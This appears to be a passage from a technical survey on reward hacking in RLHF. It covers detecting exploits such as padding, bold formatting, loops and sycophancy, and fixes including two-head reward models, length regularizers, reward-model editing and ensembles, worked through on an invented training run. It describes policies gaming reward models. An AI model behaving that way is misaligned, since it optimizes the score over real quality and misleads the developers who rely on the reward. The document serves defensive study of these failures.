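The reported error rates are hard to reconcile with these results. For length, the paper gives a false positive rate of 4.4% and a false negative rate of 6.8%. A classifier with those rates must have an AUC of at least 0.89 on the same answers, but the reported AUC is 0.79. Either the figures come from different sets of answers, or one of them is wrong. Even the reported error rates would produce many false alarms if exploits were rare. If 5% of a policy's answers were exploits, only about 53% of the flagged answers would be exploits.

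The researchers checked quality with task measures. For sycophancy, they tested whether a model kept a correct answer when the user disagreed. For code they used separate tests, and for long answers they used word overlap with reference summaries. They do not report human ratings of the flagged answers, and they note that the method may miss failures caused by flaws in the preference data. This is a serious limitation for the invented run, where most of the unwarranted reward also appeared in the held-out reward model and probably came from the preference data.

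### Reconstructing the reward from the policy's answers

The Auditor requires access to the reward model. A third method needs only answers from the policy and its baseline, along with a few known exploits. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from the relation between a reward R and the policy that maximizes it under a KL penalty:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

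where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers that have become more likely than under the baseline must have a higher reward, so the change in behavior contains information about R. To recover it, the researchers give a network one answer from the policy and several from the baseline and train it to find the policy's answer. The probability it assigns to each answer is

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

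If the policy's answer scores 2 and three baseline answers score 0, the network gives the policy's answer a probability of 71%. Training adjusts the scores to make the correct choice more probable, and the trained scores are the reconstructed reward.

The next step splits this reward into parts. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, processes the activations just before the last layer. Because that layer only adds up weighted activations, the reward is approximately a sum over features:

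$$\hat R = c + \sum_i \omega_i f_i$$

where f_i is the strength of feature i in the answer and ω_i is its effect on the reward. A developer can interpret a feature by reading the answers in which it is strongest.

To find the features behind an exploit, the method flags those that raise the reward on known exploits and whose average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above their usual contribution. Suppose one feature detects restatements of the question. It usually adds 0.05 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.10, but adds an average of 0.30 in padded answers. This is 2.5 standard deviations above its usual contribution, so the method flags it. Another feature detects specific quantities and adds an average of 0.40 in padded answers. It usually adds 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.20, so the increase is only 0.25 standard deviations and the method doesn't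 flag it.

*IR³* reports a correlation of at least 0.89 between the reconstructed and true rewards. Its features detected exploits with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for thresholds on the reward score. The paper also claims precision above 90%, but its abstract gives this figure for identifying features, while its introduction gives it for detecting answers.

Of the methods here, this one comes closest to identifying the specific exploit. But it needs examples of the exploit that someone has already judged to be bad, so it is better at explaining a known problem than at discovering a new one.

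The reconstructed reward can also differ from the one used in training because, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge, several rewards can produce the same policy. The reconstruction also reflects every change in the policy's answers, whatever caused it. If GRPO's division by length made the answers longer, the reconstructed reward would favor length even if the actual reward model did not. The developer should score edited answers with the actual reward model before attributing the change to it.

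### Activations from the policy

The policy's activations also contain information about preferences. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that two answers had more similar activations if both were preferred or both were rejected than if one was preferred and the other rejected. This difference grew in the deeper layers of the policy. Answers with similar activations also tended to receive similar rewards, so this signal alone cannot separate real quality from the reward model's mistakes.

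R2M feeds the policy's activations into the reward model's scoring layer and keeps updating that layer during training. This is meant to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes. R2M still outputs a single score and doesn't flag individual answers or identify exploits.

R2M updates the reward model without new human labels by treating the highest-reward answer to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-reward answer as rejected. If the highest-reward answer is padded, the update trains the reward model to favor padding. R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval by 5.2 to 8.0 points but the length-controlled win rate by only 2.9 to 6.1, so longer answers may account for part of the improvement.

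### Checking the flagged answers

The results for each method come from the researchers who developed it, and no independent group has replicated them. Beigi and colleagues included InfoRM in their comparison of fixes but did not test its outlier alarm. *Adversarial Reward Auditing* shares all five of its authors with *IR³*, so neither paper independently checks the other. A developer who uses one of these methods should therefore have people rate the answers it flags.

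In the invented run, the developer trains InfoRM on the existing preference data and estimates the normal range from 5,000 additional SFT answers. The alarm flags 2% of new SFT answers, 4% of the middle checkpoint's answers and 24% of the final policy's (120 of 500). In the existing human ratings, the flagged answers have a win rate of 30%, compared with 46% for the rest. The 16-point difference has a 95% interval of about 6 to 25 points, so the flagged answers are worse on average.

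However, the alarm may only be detecting padding. All 120 flagged answers come from the 300 pairs in which the final policy's answer was long and the SFT model's was short. The other 180 long answers in those pairs have a win rate of 40%. Compared with these, the flagged answers differ by only 10 points, with an interval of about −1 to 21, so it is unclear whether the alarm adds any information beyond a word count.

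The developer runs the 120 flagged answers through InfoRM again, using the trimmed versions from the earlier editing test. Of these, 85 return to the normal range, so padding explains most of the flags. The other 35 are still unusual without the padding, so they are the best place to look for an exploit that the earlier tests missed.

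## Candidate fixes and what they did when tried

Developers can counter an exploit by changing the preference data, the design of the reward model or the way the policy trains, or by editing a trained reward model. The trials below cover length far more thoroughly than formatting or broken text, and people compared the resulting policies' answers in only two of them.

### Early measures against length

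In 2023 Singhal and colleagues made four separate changes to PPO to stop it from lengthening answers. The first tripled the weight of the KL penalty, from 0.04 to 0.12. Higher weights kept the policy from learning. The second added a length penalty to the reward:

$$R' = R + \left(1-\frac{\text{len}(y)}{N}\right)\sigma$$

Here N is a length the policy should not exceed, and σ is a running average of the rewards' standard deviation. An answer of length N/2 gains σ/2, and one of length 2N loses σ. The third change replaced answers above a length limit with random answers from the same batch, so that no update encouraged the long ones.

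The fourth fix, reward scaling, subtracted a running mean from each reward and divided the result by the standard deviation, σ. Since σ hardly changed during training, this is close to multiplying the KL penalty by σ and leaving the reward unchanged.

The table gives the average length in tokens and the simulated win rate against ordinary PPO:

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
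| SFT model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Ordinary PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Long answers dropped | 127, 48% | failed | failed |

In the failed runs, the reward did not rise during training. In all the other runs, answers were still longer than the SFT model's and received less reward than with ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, reward scaling removed most of the growth in length with almost no reduction in win rate. On RLCD, the stronger KL penalty produced slightly longer answers than ordinary PPO. The simulated judge may be biased toward longer answers, so its ratings of the shorter ones may be too low.

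Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, identify a weakness in this length penalty. It charges σ/N per token, but removing the correlation between reward and length requires a charge of

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,\text{len})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{len})} = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_{\text{len}}}$$

where ρ is the correlation. If ρ is 0.72, rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and lengths one of 60 tokens, the right charge is 0.012 per token. With N at 250, the penalty charges only 0.004, a third of that. The right charge also changes during training as the policy's answers change. Chen and colleagues therefore used a constant charge and tuned it by hand, which gave better results than no penalty.

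A fixed penalty per token applies equally to padding and useful text. In the invented run, trimming 90 words of padding from the average answer lowered its reward by 0.40, or about 0.0044 per word. A penalty of 0.0044 per word would cancel the reward for padding, but it would also lower the reward for an answer with a necessary 30-word warning by 0.13.

### Changing the preference data

Singhal and colleagues also trained new reward models on preference data balanced by length. They deleted pairs until the preferred answer was longer by a given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount. For example, if it was about 20 tokens longer in 600 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 400, they would delete 200 of the 600.

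Another method added pairs of mismatched answers. It took the rejected answer to one prompt and marked it as better than a preferred answer to a different prompt. Length doesn't help much with such pairs, because the reward model has to recognize which answer fits the prompt. A third method kept only pairs on which an earlier reward model had been unsure. The table gives each reward model's accuracy and its within-prompt correlation with length:

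| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Mismatched pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |
| Uncertain pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

Balancing removed the length correlation on WebGPT but left the reward model barely more accurate than chance. It worked much better on Stack, where the policy trained with the balanced reward model averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model, and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. A judge biased toward long answers would have favored ordinary PPO, so that bias can't explain the result. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the length correlation, and the policy won only 44% of comparisons.

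Adding mismatched pairs roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT without reducing accuracy on any dataset. The resulting policies won 49% of comparisons with ordinary PPO on WebGPT, 58% on Stack and 44% on RLCD, where their answers were also longer than ordinary PPO's. No change to the data or to PPO worked on all three datasets.

### A separate output for length

A developer can keep the pairs in which length predicts the preference, have a second model learn the effect of length, and then discard that model. *Loose lips sink ships* introduced a method of this kind. It trains a 7-billion-parameter reward model together with a 560-million-parameter one so that their combined output predicts people's choices. The small model receives text with random noise added, so it can learn little beyond simple features such as length. PPO then uses the reward from the large model alone.

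People preferred the resulting policy's answers to ordinary PPO's 57.5% of the time, counting each tie as half a win, and the answers were about 15% shorter. The researchers caution that people rated only a limited number of answers.

Chen and colleagues use a single reward model with two outputs, or heads, one for quality (Q) and one for length (L). The sum of the two has to predict people's choices:

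$$\mathcal L_{\text{rank}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(r^Q_w+r^L_w-r^Q_l-r^L_l\right)$$

where w marks the preferred answer and l the rejected one. A second loss separates the heads:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{length}} = \left|\rho(r^Q,\text{len})\right|-\rho(r^L,\text{len})$$

Here ρ is the correlation over a training batch. The loss is lowest, at −1, when the quality head is uncorrelated with length and the length head is perfectly correlated with length. A third loss keeps the two heads' weights perpendicular so that they use different parts of the model's activations. If a preferred answer scores 1.5 points higher and 1.0 of those points comes from the length head, only the 0.5 from the quality head counts toward the policy's reward.

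The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. When the preferred answer was the shorter one, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, which is still below chance. The quality head apparently still tended to score the longer of two answers higher, even though its scores had almost no correlation with length overall. One possible reason is that each training batch mixes prompts. The correlation over all answers can be zero while longer answers to each prompt still score higher, as in the earlier example of questions about capitals and essays. Another is that the longer answers often had other qualities that raised their scores.

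Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and compared each method's best GPT-4 rating at a given average length. With the ordinary reward model, a stronger KL penalty limited length but lowered the ratings. Tighter limits on the size of PPO's updates helped a little, as did a well-chosen cap on the reward. The researchers found no simple rule for combining these settings. The two-head model did better at every average length from 210 tokens up (the SFT model averaged 220), with both PPO and a simpler algorithm called ReMax.

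Eight college students also compared policies whose answers were about the same length, using 60 prompts. They preferred the policies trained with the two-head model over those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty, most clearly among the longest answers. Because the lengths were matched, this is good evidence that the improvement came not just from shorter answers, though 60 prompts are too few to measure its size.

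### When the effect of length is not a straight line

A correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, but a reward model may favor length only up to a point. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* describes FiMi-RM, which learns the shape of the relation first. After ordinary reward model training, a small network f receives only an answer's length and learns to produce values that correlate as strongly as possible with the reward. The reward model then trains on

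$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{BT}} + \left|\rho\big(r,\,f(\text{len})\big)\right|$$

where the first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second term penalizes the reward model for following the fitted curve. Since this changes the curve, the two networks take turns, with eight training steps each.

The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then became much flatter and in some cases fell slightly. A constant penalty per token would be too small below that length and too large above it. In the invented run, padding still raised the reward for answers longer than 200 words, so the developer would have to fit a new curve rather than copy this one.

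The researchers compared four reward models built on each of two language models. They split the accuracy by whether people had preferred the longer answer:

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B, longer preferred | Qwen2.5-7B, shorter preferred | Gemma2-9B, longer preferred | Gemma2-9B, shorter preferred |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
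| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

People preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs, so a reward model can raise its overall accuracy by favoring length. If they had preferred the longer answer in exactly half the pairs, FiMi-RM's accuracy would be 69.7% on Qwen and 67.7% on Gemma, compared with 68.8% and 64.2% for the ordinary models. A small drop in overall accuracy after a length fix, such as ODIN's 0.9 points, therefore does not necessarily mean that the reward model has become worse at judging answers.

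The researchers tested the effect on policies by having each reward model label 8,000 pairs of answers and training Qwen on the labels with DPO. With FiMi-RM's labels, the average answer fell from 254 tokens to 174, and the length-controlled win rate, judged by GPT-4, rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. Best-of-8 sampling gave similar results. The researchers did not try PPO, which trains the policy on its own new answers and so gives it more opportunity to find any preference for length that remains in the reward model.

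Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, avoid fitting a curve. They sort answers into M length bins and require the rewards to have the same distribution in every bin. To measure the difference between two bins, they use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big(\mathbb E_{P}[f]-\mathbb E_{Q}[f]\big)^2$$

This looks for the function f, from a large set of smooth functions, whose averages in the two bins differ most. It is zero if the distributions are the same, and it detects differences in spread or shape as well as in the mean. The reward model trains on the usual loss plus a penalty over all pairs of bins:

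$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{BT}}+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}(P_m,P_{m'})$$

The method is called causal regularization because a reward that length does not influence should have the same distribution at every length. Equal distributions do not prove that length has no influence, however, because its effects can cancel out. The requirement can also be unfair if longer answers really are better on average, so a conditional version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers.

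Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B with PPO and many penalty weights. Both versions beat the SFT model more often than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty did. With larger weights, the reward model ranked shorter answers higher.

They also tested sycophancy by planting the phrase "Yes, you are right" in 80% of the preferred answers. After PPO with an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of test prompts. That share was 63% with the basic penalty and 20% with the conditional one. But on movie reviews, the conditional penalty made a policy worse at classifying sentiment. In one test, its accuracy on reviews that mentioned music fell from 74% to 56%, while the basic penalty raised it to 88%. Neither penalty is a safe default, so a developer should check accuracy on the task itself.

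### Removing a preference for formatting

The most obvious fix for a format exploit is to delete formatted answers from the preference data. In the earlier injection experiment, a reward model trained on data filtered this way still preferred bold text in 57.5% of pairs. The filtered data had no comparisons between answers with and without bold, so the model must have extrapolated from other features or from its pretraining.

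In a later comparison by Zhang and colleagues, filtering did bring the preference for bold down to 49%. With 200 test pairs, the two results could differ by chance. The drawbacks of filtering are clearer. It deleted 57% of the preference pairs, and the reward model became less accurate in all four categories of RewardBench.

Zhang and colleagues then adapted Chen and colleagues' two heads to formatting by replacing the length of an answer with its number of bold words or list items. This ran into a problem that length doesn't have. Fewer than 2% of the answers contained bold text, so many batches had none, and a correlation with a column of zeros is undefined. They therefore grouped the pairs with formatting together and skipped the correlation loss for batches without any. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the formatted version of an answer, followed by its RewardBench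 accuracy:

| Reward model | Bold | Lists | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two heads for bold, mixed batches | 53.5% | – | 81.5% | 60.9% | 70.7% | 77.6% |
| Two heads for bold, grouped batches | 52.5% | – | 97.5% | 71.1% | 83.0% | 87.3% |
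| Two heads for both, grouped batches | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

The correction removed nearly all of the preference for formatting, with almost no loss of accuracy, when batches were grouped. Without grouping, it did more damage than deleting the data. Zhang and colleagues call this an initial study. It measures the effect on the reward model, and a policy might still learn to use a kind of formatting that nobody counted, such as headers or tables.

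The correction is also meant to make the reward model completely indifferent. Raters may share the preference it removes, so the developer should first ask them to compare edited answers.

### Editing a trained reward model

Two methods from 2026 modify an existing reward model instead of training a new one. Both use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a combination of a few features.

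Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, start with 500 pairs of answers that have the same words with and without Markdown, the markup for bold text, lists and headers. For each feature they calculate how much more active it is in the Markdown version. They look for features with a large average difference μ and a small variance σ² across the pairs:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\bar\mu}{\bar\sigma+\epsilon}$$

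The bars indicate that both quantities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and ε prevents division by zero. The fix sets the ten highest-scoring features to zero whenever the reward model processes an answer, then converts the result back into ordinary activations. Most of the top candidates were in the second to fourth layers of the network, which is plausible for something as superficial as asterisks and hyphens.

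Sun and colleagues tested the method on six reward models, using the Hard part of RM-Bench, where a wrong answer may look better than the right one. Accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on average, and they report that overall performance remained stable. The method needs no preference labels, but it needs an autoencoder already trained for the same family of language models.

Converting activations into features and back also changes the reward by itself, by an average of 0.65 to 1.14 points across the layers used. Only differences between scores count, so this could change which answer wins if the shift varies between answers. Developers should also score answers with the conversion alone, to separate its effect from that of removing features.

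Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, change only the last layer of the reward model, which multiplies the final activations h by a list of weights w. They first train an autoencoder so that particular features stand for chosen attributes, such as length, confidence or sycophancy. For attribute a, they find the direction C in the activations that varies with it, then remove part of that direction from the weights:

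$$w_a = w-\lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C$$

Suppose the weights w are (2, 1) and C is (1, 0). With λ at 1, the new weights are (0, 1), and the first activation no longer affects the reward. With λ at 0.5, they are (1, 1), and the first activation has half its original effect. The λ chosen for each attribute is the one that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preferences by more than a set amount.

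For a new set of answers, BiasReducer ranks the attributes by how strongly the reward varies with each and, separately, by how much each attribute's edit would change the scores. It adds the two ranks and applies the edits for the top-ranked attributes. This step uses the original scores but no human choices, so it can identify what a reward model responds to but not whether people agree.

Across five reward models, combining several edits raised accuracy by an average of 8.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench and by 18.0 points on a test built from Arena votes in which style conflicts with people's choices. One reward model went from 20% to 56% on the Arena test. Some of these gains could come from overcorrection. If style always points to the wrong answer in a test, a reward model that penalizes style will do at least as well as one that ignores it. A test in which the better answer is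 also longer or more formatted would expose this problem.

Liu and colleagues also used an edited reward model for best-of-n sampling and for training policies with GRPO. By Claude Sonnet 5's ratings, the outputs had less needless text and less sycophancy at comparable quality. The edit takes little computation, so a developer who lacks the resources to retrain the reward model could try it first.

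### Loops, gibberish and endless answers

The quickest remedy for broken text is to go back to a checkpoint from before it spread. The developers who saw PPO produce incomplete sentences did this. In the invented run, the middle checkpoint has a human win rate of 60% and needs no further training. But if the reward model scores loops highly, training further from that checkpoint will probably produce them again.

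A stronger KL penalty works against gibberish but does little against loops. With β at 0.05, the penalty subtracts 0.66 from the reward for a gibberish token that has a probability of 50% under the policy and one in a million under the SFT model. It subtracts only 0.002 for a token inside a loop that has a probability of 99% under the policy and 95% under the SFT model. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty may also do no more for quality than stopping the run earlier.

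*Loose lips sink ships* compared PPO on a summarization task with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one. Without the penalty, the policy wrote summaries more than four times as long (220 against 51) and lost 58% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. The penalty clearly helped here, but the test does not show that tripling an existing penalty would help.

Rules aimed at a particular breakdown are more precise. For endless answers, the developer can replace the reward whenever the answer does not end by itself:

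$$R'(y)=\begin{cases}R(y) & \text{if } y \text{ ends within the token limit}\\ r_{\min} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The value r_min should be lower than the scores of ordinary answers. The length limit should be generous, because the rule also penalizes good answers that need to be longer. Dropping unfinished answers from training, as Singhal and colleagues did with long ones, is milder because it stops rewarding them without discouraging them.

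For loops, the developer can subtract a penalty based on the repeated share s of four-word sequences:

$$R'(y)=R(y)-c\,\max(0,\,s-s_0)$$

In the invented run, loops have a repeated share of 0.80 and other answers 0.05. With s₀ at 0.20 and c at 3, a loop loses 1.8 points, which lowers the loops' mean reward from 1.9 to 0.1. The other answers lose nothing, so their mean stays at 0.88, well above that of the loops. However, the policy may learn forms of repetition that the score doesn't detect, as apparently happened in the *Stop Summation* runs. A person should therefore keep reading the outputs, and the developer should monitor repetition with a measure that the reward doesn't use.

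Some developers also change how the policy samples its answers. The PPO runs in *Loose lips sink ships* used a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely if the answer already contains them. This can keep loops out of the training samples without teaching the policy to avoid them, so developers should also test the policy with the penalty turned off.

### Fresh labels for the policy's own answers

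Rules and penalties leave the reward model's mistake in place. To correct it, the developer can sample answers from the current policy, have people compare them, add these comparisons to the preference data and retrain the reward model. The new comparisons supply human choices where the reward model previously had to extrapolate, such as on 600-word answers or repetitive text. Chen and colleagues trace this approach to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

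Random sampling is a slow way to correct a rare fault. If 2% of answers contain loops, raters would have to read 10,000 answers to see 200 with loops. It is better to select answers with a high share of repeated text or an unusually high reward, and add a random sample so that the new data also covers ordinary answers.

The invented run already has 500 human comparisons between the final policy and the SFT model. People disagreed with the reward model in 208 of them, and these are the pairs it needs to learn from. Once the developer trains on them, they can no longer serve as a test, so the next evaluation needs new prompts and new ratings.

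Relabeling is expensive, and Chen and colleagues point out that it also works only if the ratings are good enough and the raters' own biases are under control. In the invented run, raters preferred trimmed answers to padded ones, so new labels should reduce the reward for padding. If raters liked flattery or failed to check facts, new labels would train the reward model to favor flattery or overlook factual errors.

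### Ensembles for errors nobody has identified

All the measures so far, apart from relabeling and stopping early, require someone to know what is wrong. An ensemble of reward models does not. The developer trains several reward models with different random seeds or different parts of the data, and gives the policy a cautious combination of their scores:

$$R=\min_k r_k \qquad\text{or}\qquad R=\bar r-c\,s_r$$

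where r̄ is the mean of the scores, s_r is their standard deviation and c sets the degree of caution. Suppose three reward models score a loop 1.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The minimum is 0.5, so the policy gains nothing from the first model's mistake. If they score a padded answer 1.2, 1.1 and 1.3, the minimum is 1.1, and the padding earns almost as much as before.

Chen and colleagues cite *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023), in which ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. This is probably because the members share errors, just as a training reward model and a held-out one do.

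In the invented run, the reward rose by 0.90 under the training reward model and by 0.70 under the held-out one. An ensemble of the two would have removed at most roughly 0.20 of the gain, leaving most of the reward for padding and formatting. It would also have doubled the compute needed for scoring. Averaging the weights of several reward models into a single model avoids the extra compute, but it also can't remove an error that all of them have learned.

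### Using a fix to test the diagnosis

Trying a fix also tests the diagnosis. If a developer removes the reward for one feature, retrains the policy and finds that the ratings recover, the result supports the diagnosis. Retraining tests more than editing finished answers does, because it shows what the policy learns without that reward.

A fix should change as little as possible besides the exploit it targets. A stronger KL penalty, an earlier checkpoint or an ensemble can reduce several exploits at once. If the ratings recover after one of these, the policy was probably overoptimized, but the developer still doesn't know whether padding, formatting or loops had lowered them. A reward model with a separate head for length is more informative because it leaves the rewards for other features mostly unchanged.

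In the invented run, the developer trains a two-head reward model on the original preference data, then trains a new policy from the SFT model with the same prompts, settings and number of steps. As a control, the developer also repeats the original procedure with a new random seed for both the ordinary reward model and the policy. Raters compare both new policies with the SFT model on 500 prompts:

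| Policy | Average words | Human win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original final policy | 330 | 42% |
| Repeat with a new seed | 322 | 43% |
| Two-head reward model | 215 | 56% |

The policy did poorly in the repeat too, so the first result was not an accident of one run. The new policy reached 56%, which is 13 points better than the repeat (95% interval about 7 to 19) and close to the 55% that the trimming test predicted. These two results are strong evidence that the reward for padding caused most of the decline.

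If the answers had become shorter but the win rate had stayed near 42%, padding would have been a less likely cause. It would also have been possible that the fix had removed useful text, or that the policy had turned to another exploit (bias substitution). If the answers had stayed at 330 words, the developer would have learned nothing about how padding affects the ratings, because the padding would still have been there. The next possible cause to check would then have been the optimizer, particularly GRPO's division by answer length.

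The order in which to try fixes depends on the evidence for each exploit and on what the fix costs:

| Exploit or fault | First fix to try | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Reward model with a separate length head | New reward model and policy run; slightly lower accuracy; may stop rewarding useful detail |
| Bold text and lists | Separate format head, with formatted pairs grouped in training | New reward model; may stop rewarding lists that people want |
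| Length or format, if retraining is too expensive | Edit with SteerRM or BiasReducer | Needs a suitable autoencoder; may overcorrect |
| Gibberish and stray tokens | Earlier checkpoint, then a stronger KL penalty | Gives up some of the reward gain; too strong a penalty stops learning |
| Loops | Repetition penalty in the reward, then fresh labels | Penalizes songs and tables; the policy may find repetition the rule misses |
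| Endless answers | Fixed low reward for unfinished answers | Penalizes sound answers that reach the limit |
| Unknown errors | Ensemble of reward models, then fresh labels | Several models to train and run; shared errors remain; new labels are expensive |

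## Checking whether a fix removed an exploit or moved it

In the invented run, the two-head reward model cut the average answer to 215 words and raised the human win rate to 56%. These figures don't show whether the policy began to exploit something else. Training still pushes the policy to raise its score, and once padding no longer earns reward, it may do so by sounding more certain or flattering the user. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studies fixes that move a policy from one exploit to another, and what evidence would rule this out.

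### Fixed answers and the policy's own answers

Developers usually test a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers, such as held-out preference pairs or a benchmark. A policy trained against the repaired model produces answers outside that set, and the fix can fail on those even if it worked in the test.

The test is weakest when the developer also used the fixed answers to fit the fix. A simple length correction changes the reward to

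$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-g\cdot\text{len}(y)$$

where g is the coefficient of length in a regression of reward on length and other features. If the developer repeats the regression with the corrected rewards, the coefficient of length will be zero, whatever the reward model has learned.

Suppose the reward rises by 0.01 per token up to 100 tokens and by 0.001 per token after that. A correction fitted to answers under 100 tokens subtracts 0.01 per token, which cancels the reward for length in those answers. But a policy that writes 200-token answers now loses 0.009 for each additional token, so training pushes it to leave out useful detail.

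In a simulation by Lamparth and colleagues, whether a correction helped depended only on which fixed answers they used to estimate it. The reward had a curved relation to the feature they were correcting. A correction estimated from answers with little of that feature raised true quality by 0.14, while one estimated from typical answers lowered it by 0.10.

The same gap appears in DPO, where the change in an answer's probability during training acts as an implicit reward. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, reports that this reward correlated only weakly with length on the preference data but substantially on the trained policy's answers. A length penalty made the answers shorter, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in reward on the policy's answers in 11 of 12 settings.

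### Possible outcomes of a fix

To classify a fix, Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies trained from the same starting model with the same KL penalty, one on the original reward and the other on the repaired reward. They measure the change in true quality and the change in unwanted features that the fix did not target. An unwanted feature is one that does not affect true quality when the other features stay the same.

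| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A change in either direction counts, so a length fix that also made answers less flattering would have a welcome "side effect". "No effect" refers only to these two measurements. If the developer in the invented run removed the reward for bold text, the policy might use much less of it, but the fix would still belong in the "no effect" cell because raters had no preference about formatting.

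### Why scores on fixed answers are not enough

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from fixed answers can reliably distinguish between success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection, even if the score uses the true quality of each of those answers. They construct four cases with the same fixed answers, original reward, repaired reward and measure of true quality, so any score on the fixed answers is identical in all four. The cases differ only in the starting model, which is enough to produce the four different outcomes.

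The construction uses three features, which can stand for length, confidence and accuracy. The original reward is their sum, but true quality is accuracy alone. The fix removes length from the reward. If the features are normally distributed in the starting model with a variance of 1, training to the optimum moves the average of feature j by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k \Sigma_{jk}\,c_k$$

where c_k is the reward for one unit of feature k, β is the weight of the KL penalty, and Σ_jk is the correlation between features j and k in the starting model. Rewarding length thus also raises any feature that tends to accompany length, and removing that reward lowers it again. With β at 1, the fix has these effects:

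| Length and confidence: correlation | Length and accuracy: correlation | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third case, the starting model's longer answers express more doubt and are slightly more accurate. Without the reward for length, the policy becomes more confident and slightly less accurate. (The published proof uses a positive correlation between length and confidence, so confidence falls where it rises here, but the argument is the same.)

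The normal distributions and linear rewards keep the formulas simple, and the proof limits the features to a large finite range so that rewards stay bounded. The proof shows that such cases exist but doesn't establish how common they are. It also depends on the fixed answers coming from somewhere other than the starting model. If they do come from the starting model, a developer who knows β can estimate what each policy would write by weighting each answer by e^{r/β}, first with the original reward and then with the repaired one. The estimate becomes unreliable when a policy favors answers that the starting model rarely produces, as happens with many exploits.

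Fixed benchmarks are still useful, though a higher score doesn't guarantee a better policy. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025) that used ten reward models trained on labels with different amounts of noise. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting policies was 0.75 with best-of-n and 0.61 with PPO.

Ranking accuracy also ignores the size of the rewards. If a fix halves every score, the same answer wins each comparison, but the policy trains as though β had doubled. The policy then stays closer to the starting model, which may by itself make its answers shorter. A developer could easily credit the length correction with an improvement that came from weaker optimization.

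A matching theorem shows that the two measurements on the policies' answers are enough to identify the outcome. The proof is short because they also define the outcomes, but the assumptions are hard to meet. The developer has to know true quality and have a complete list of unwanted features. The rewards and features must be bounded, no feature may duplicate others, and each must be able to vary while the others stay the same. That last condition can fail for simple counts, since a three-word answer has little room for exclamation marks. With a limited number of answers, the developer also has to decide how small a change to treat as no change.

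### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

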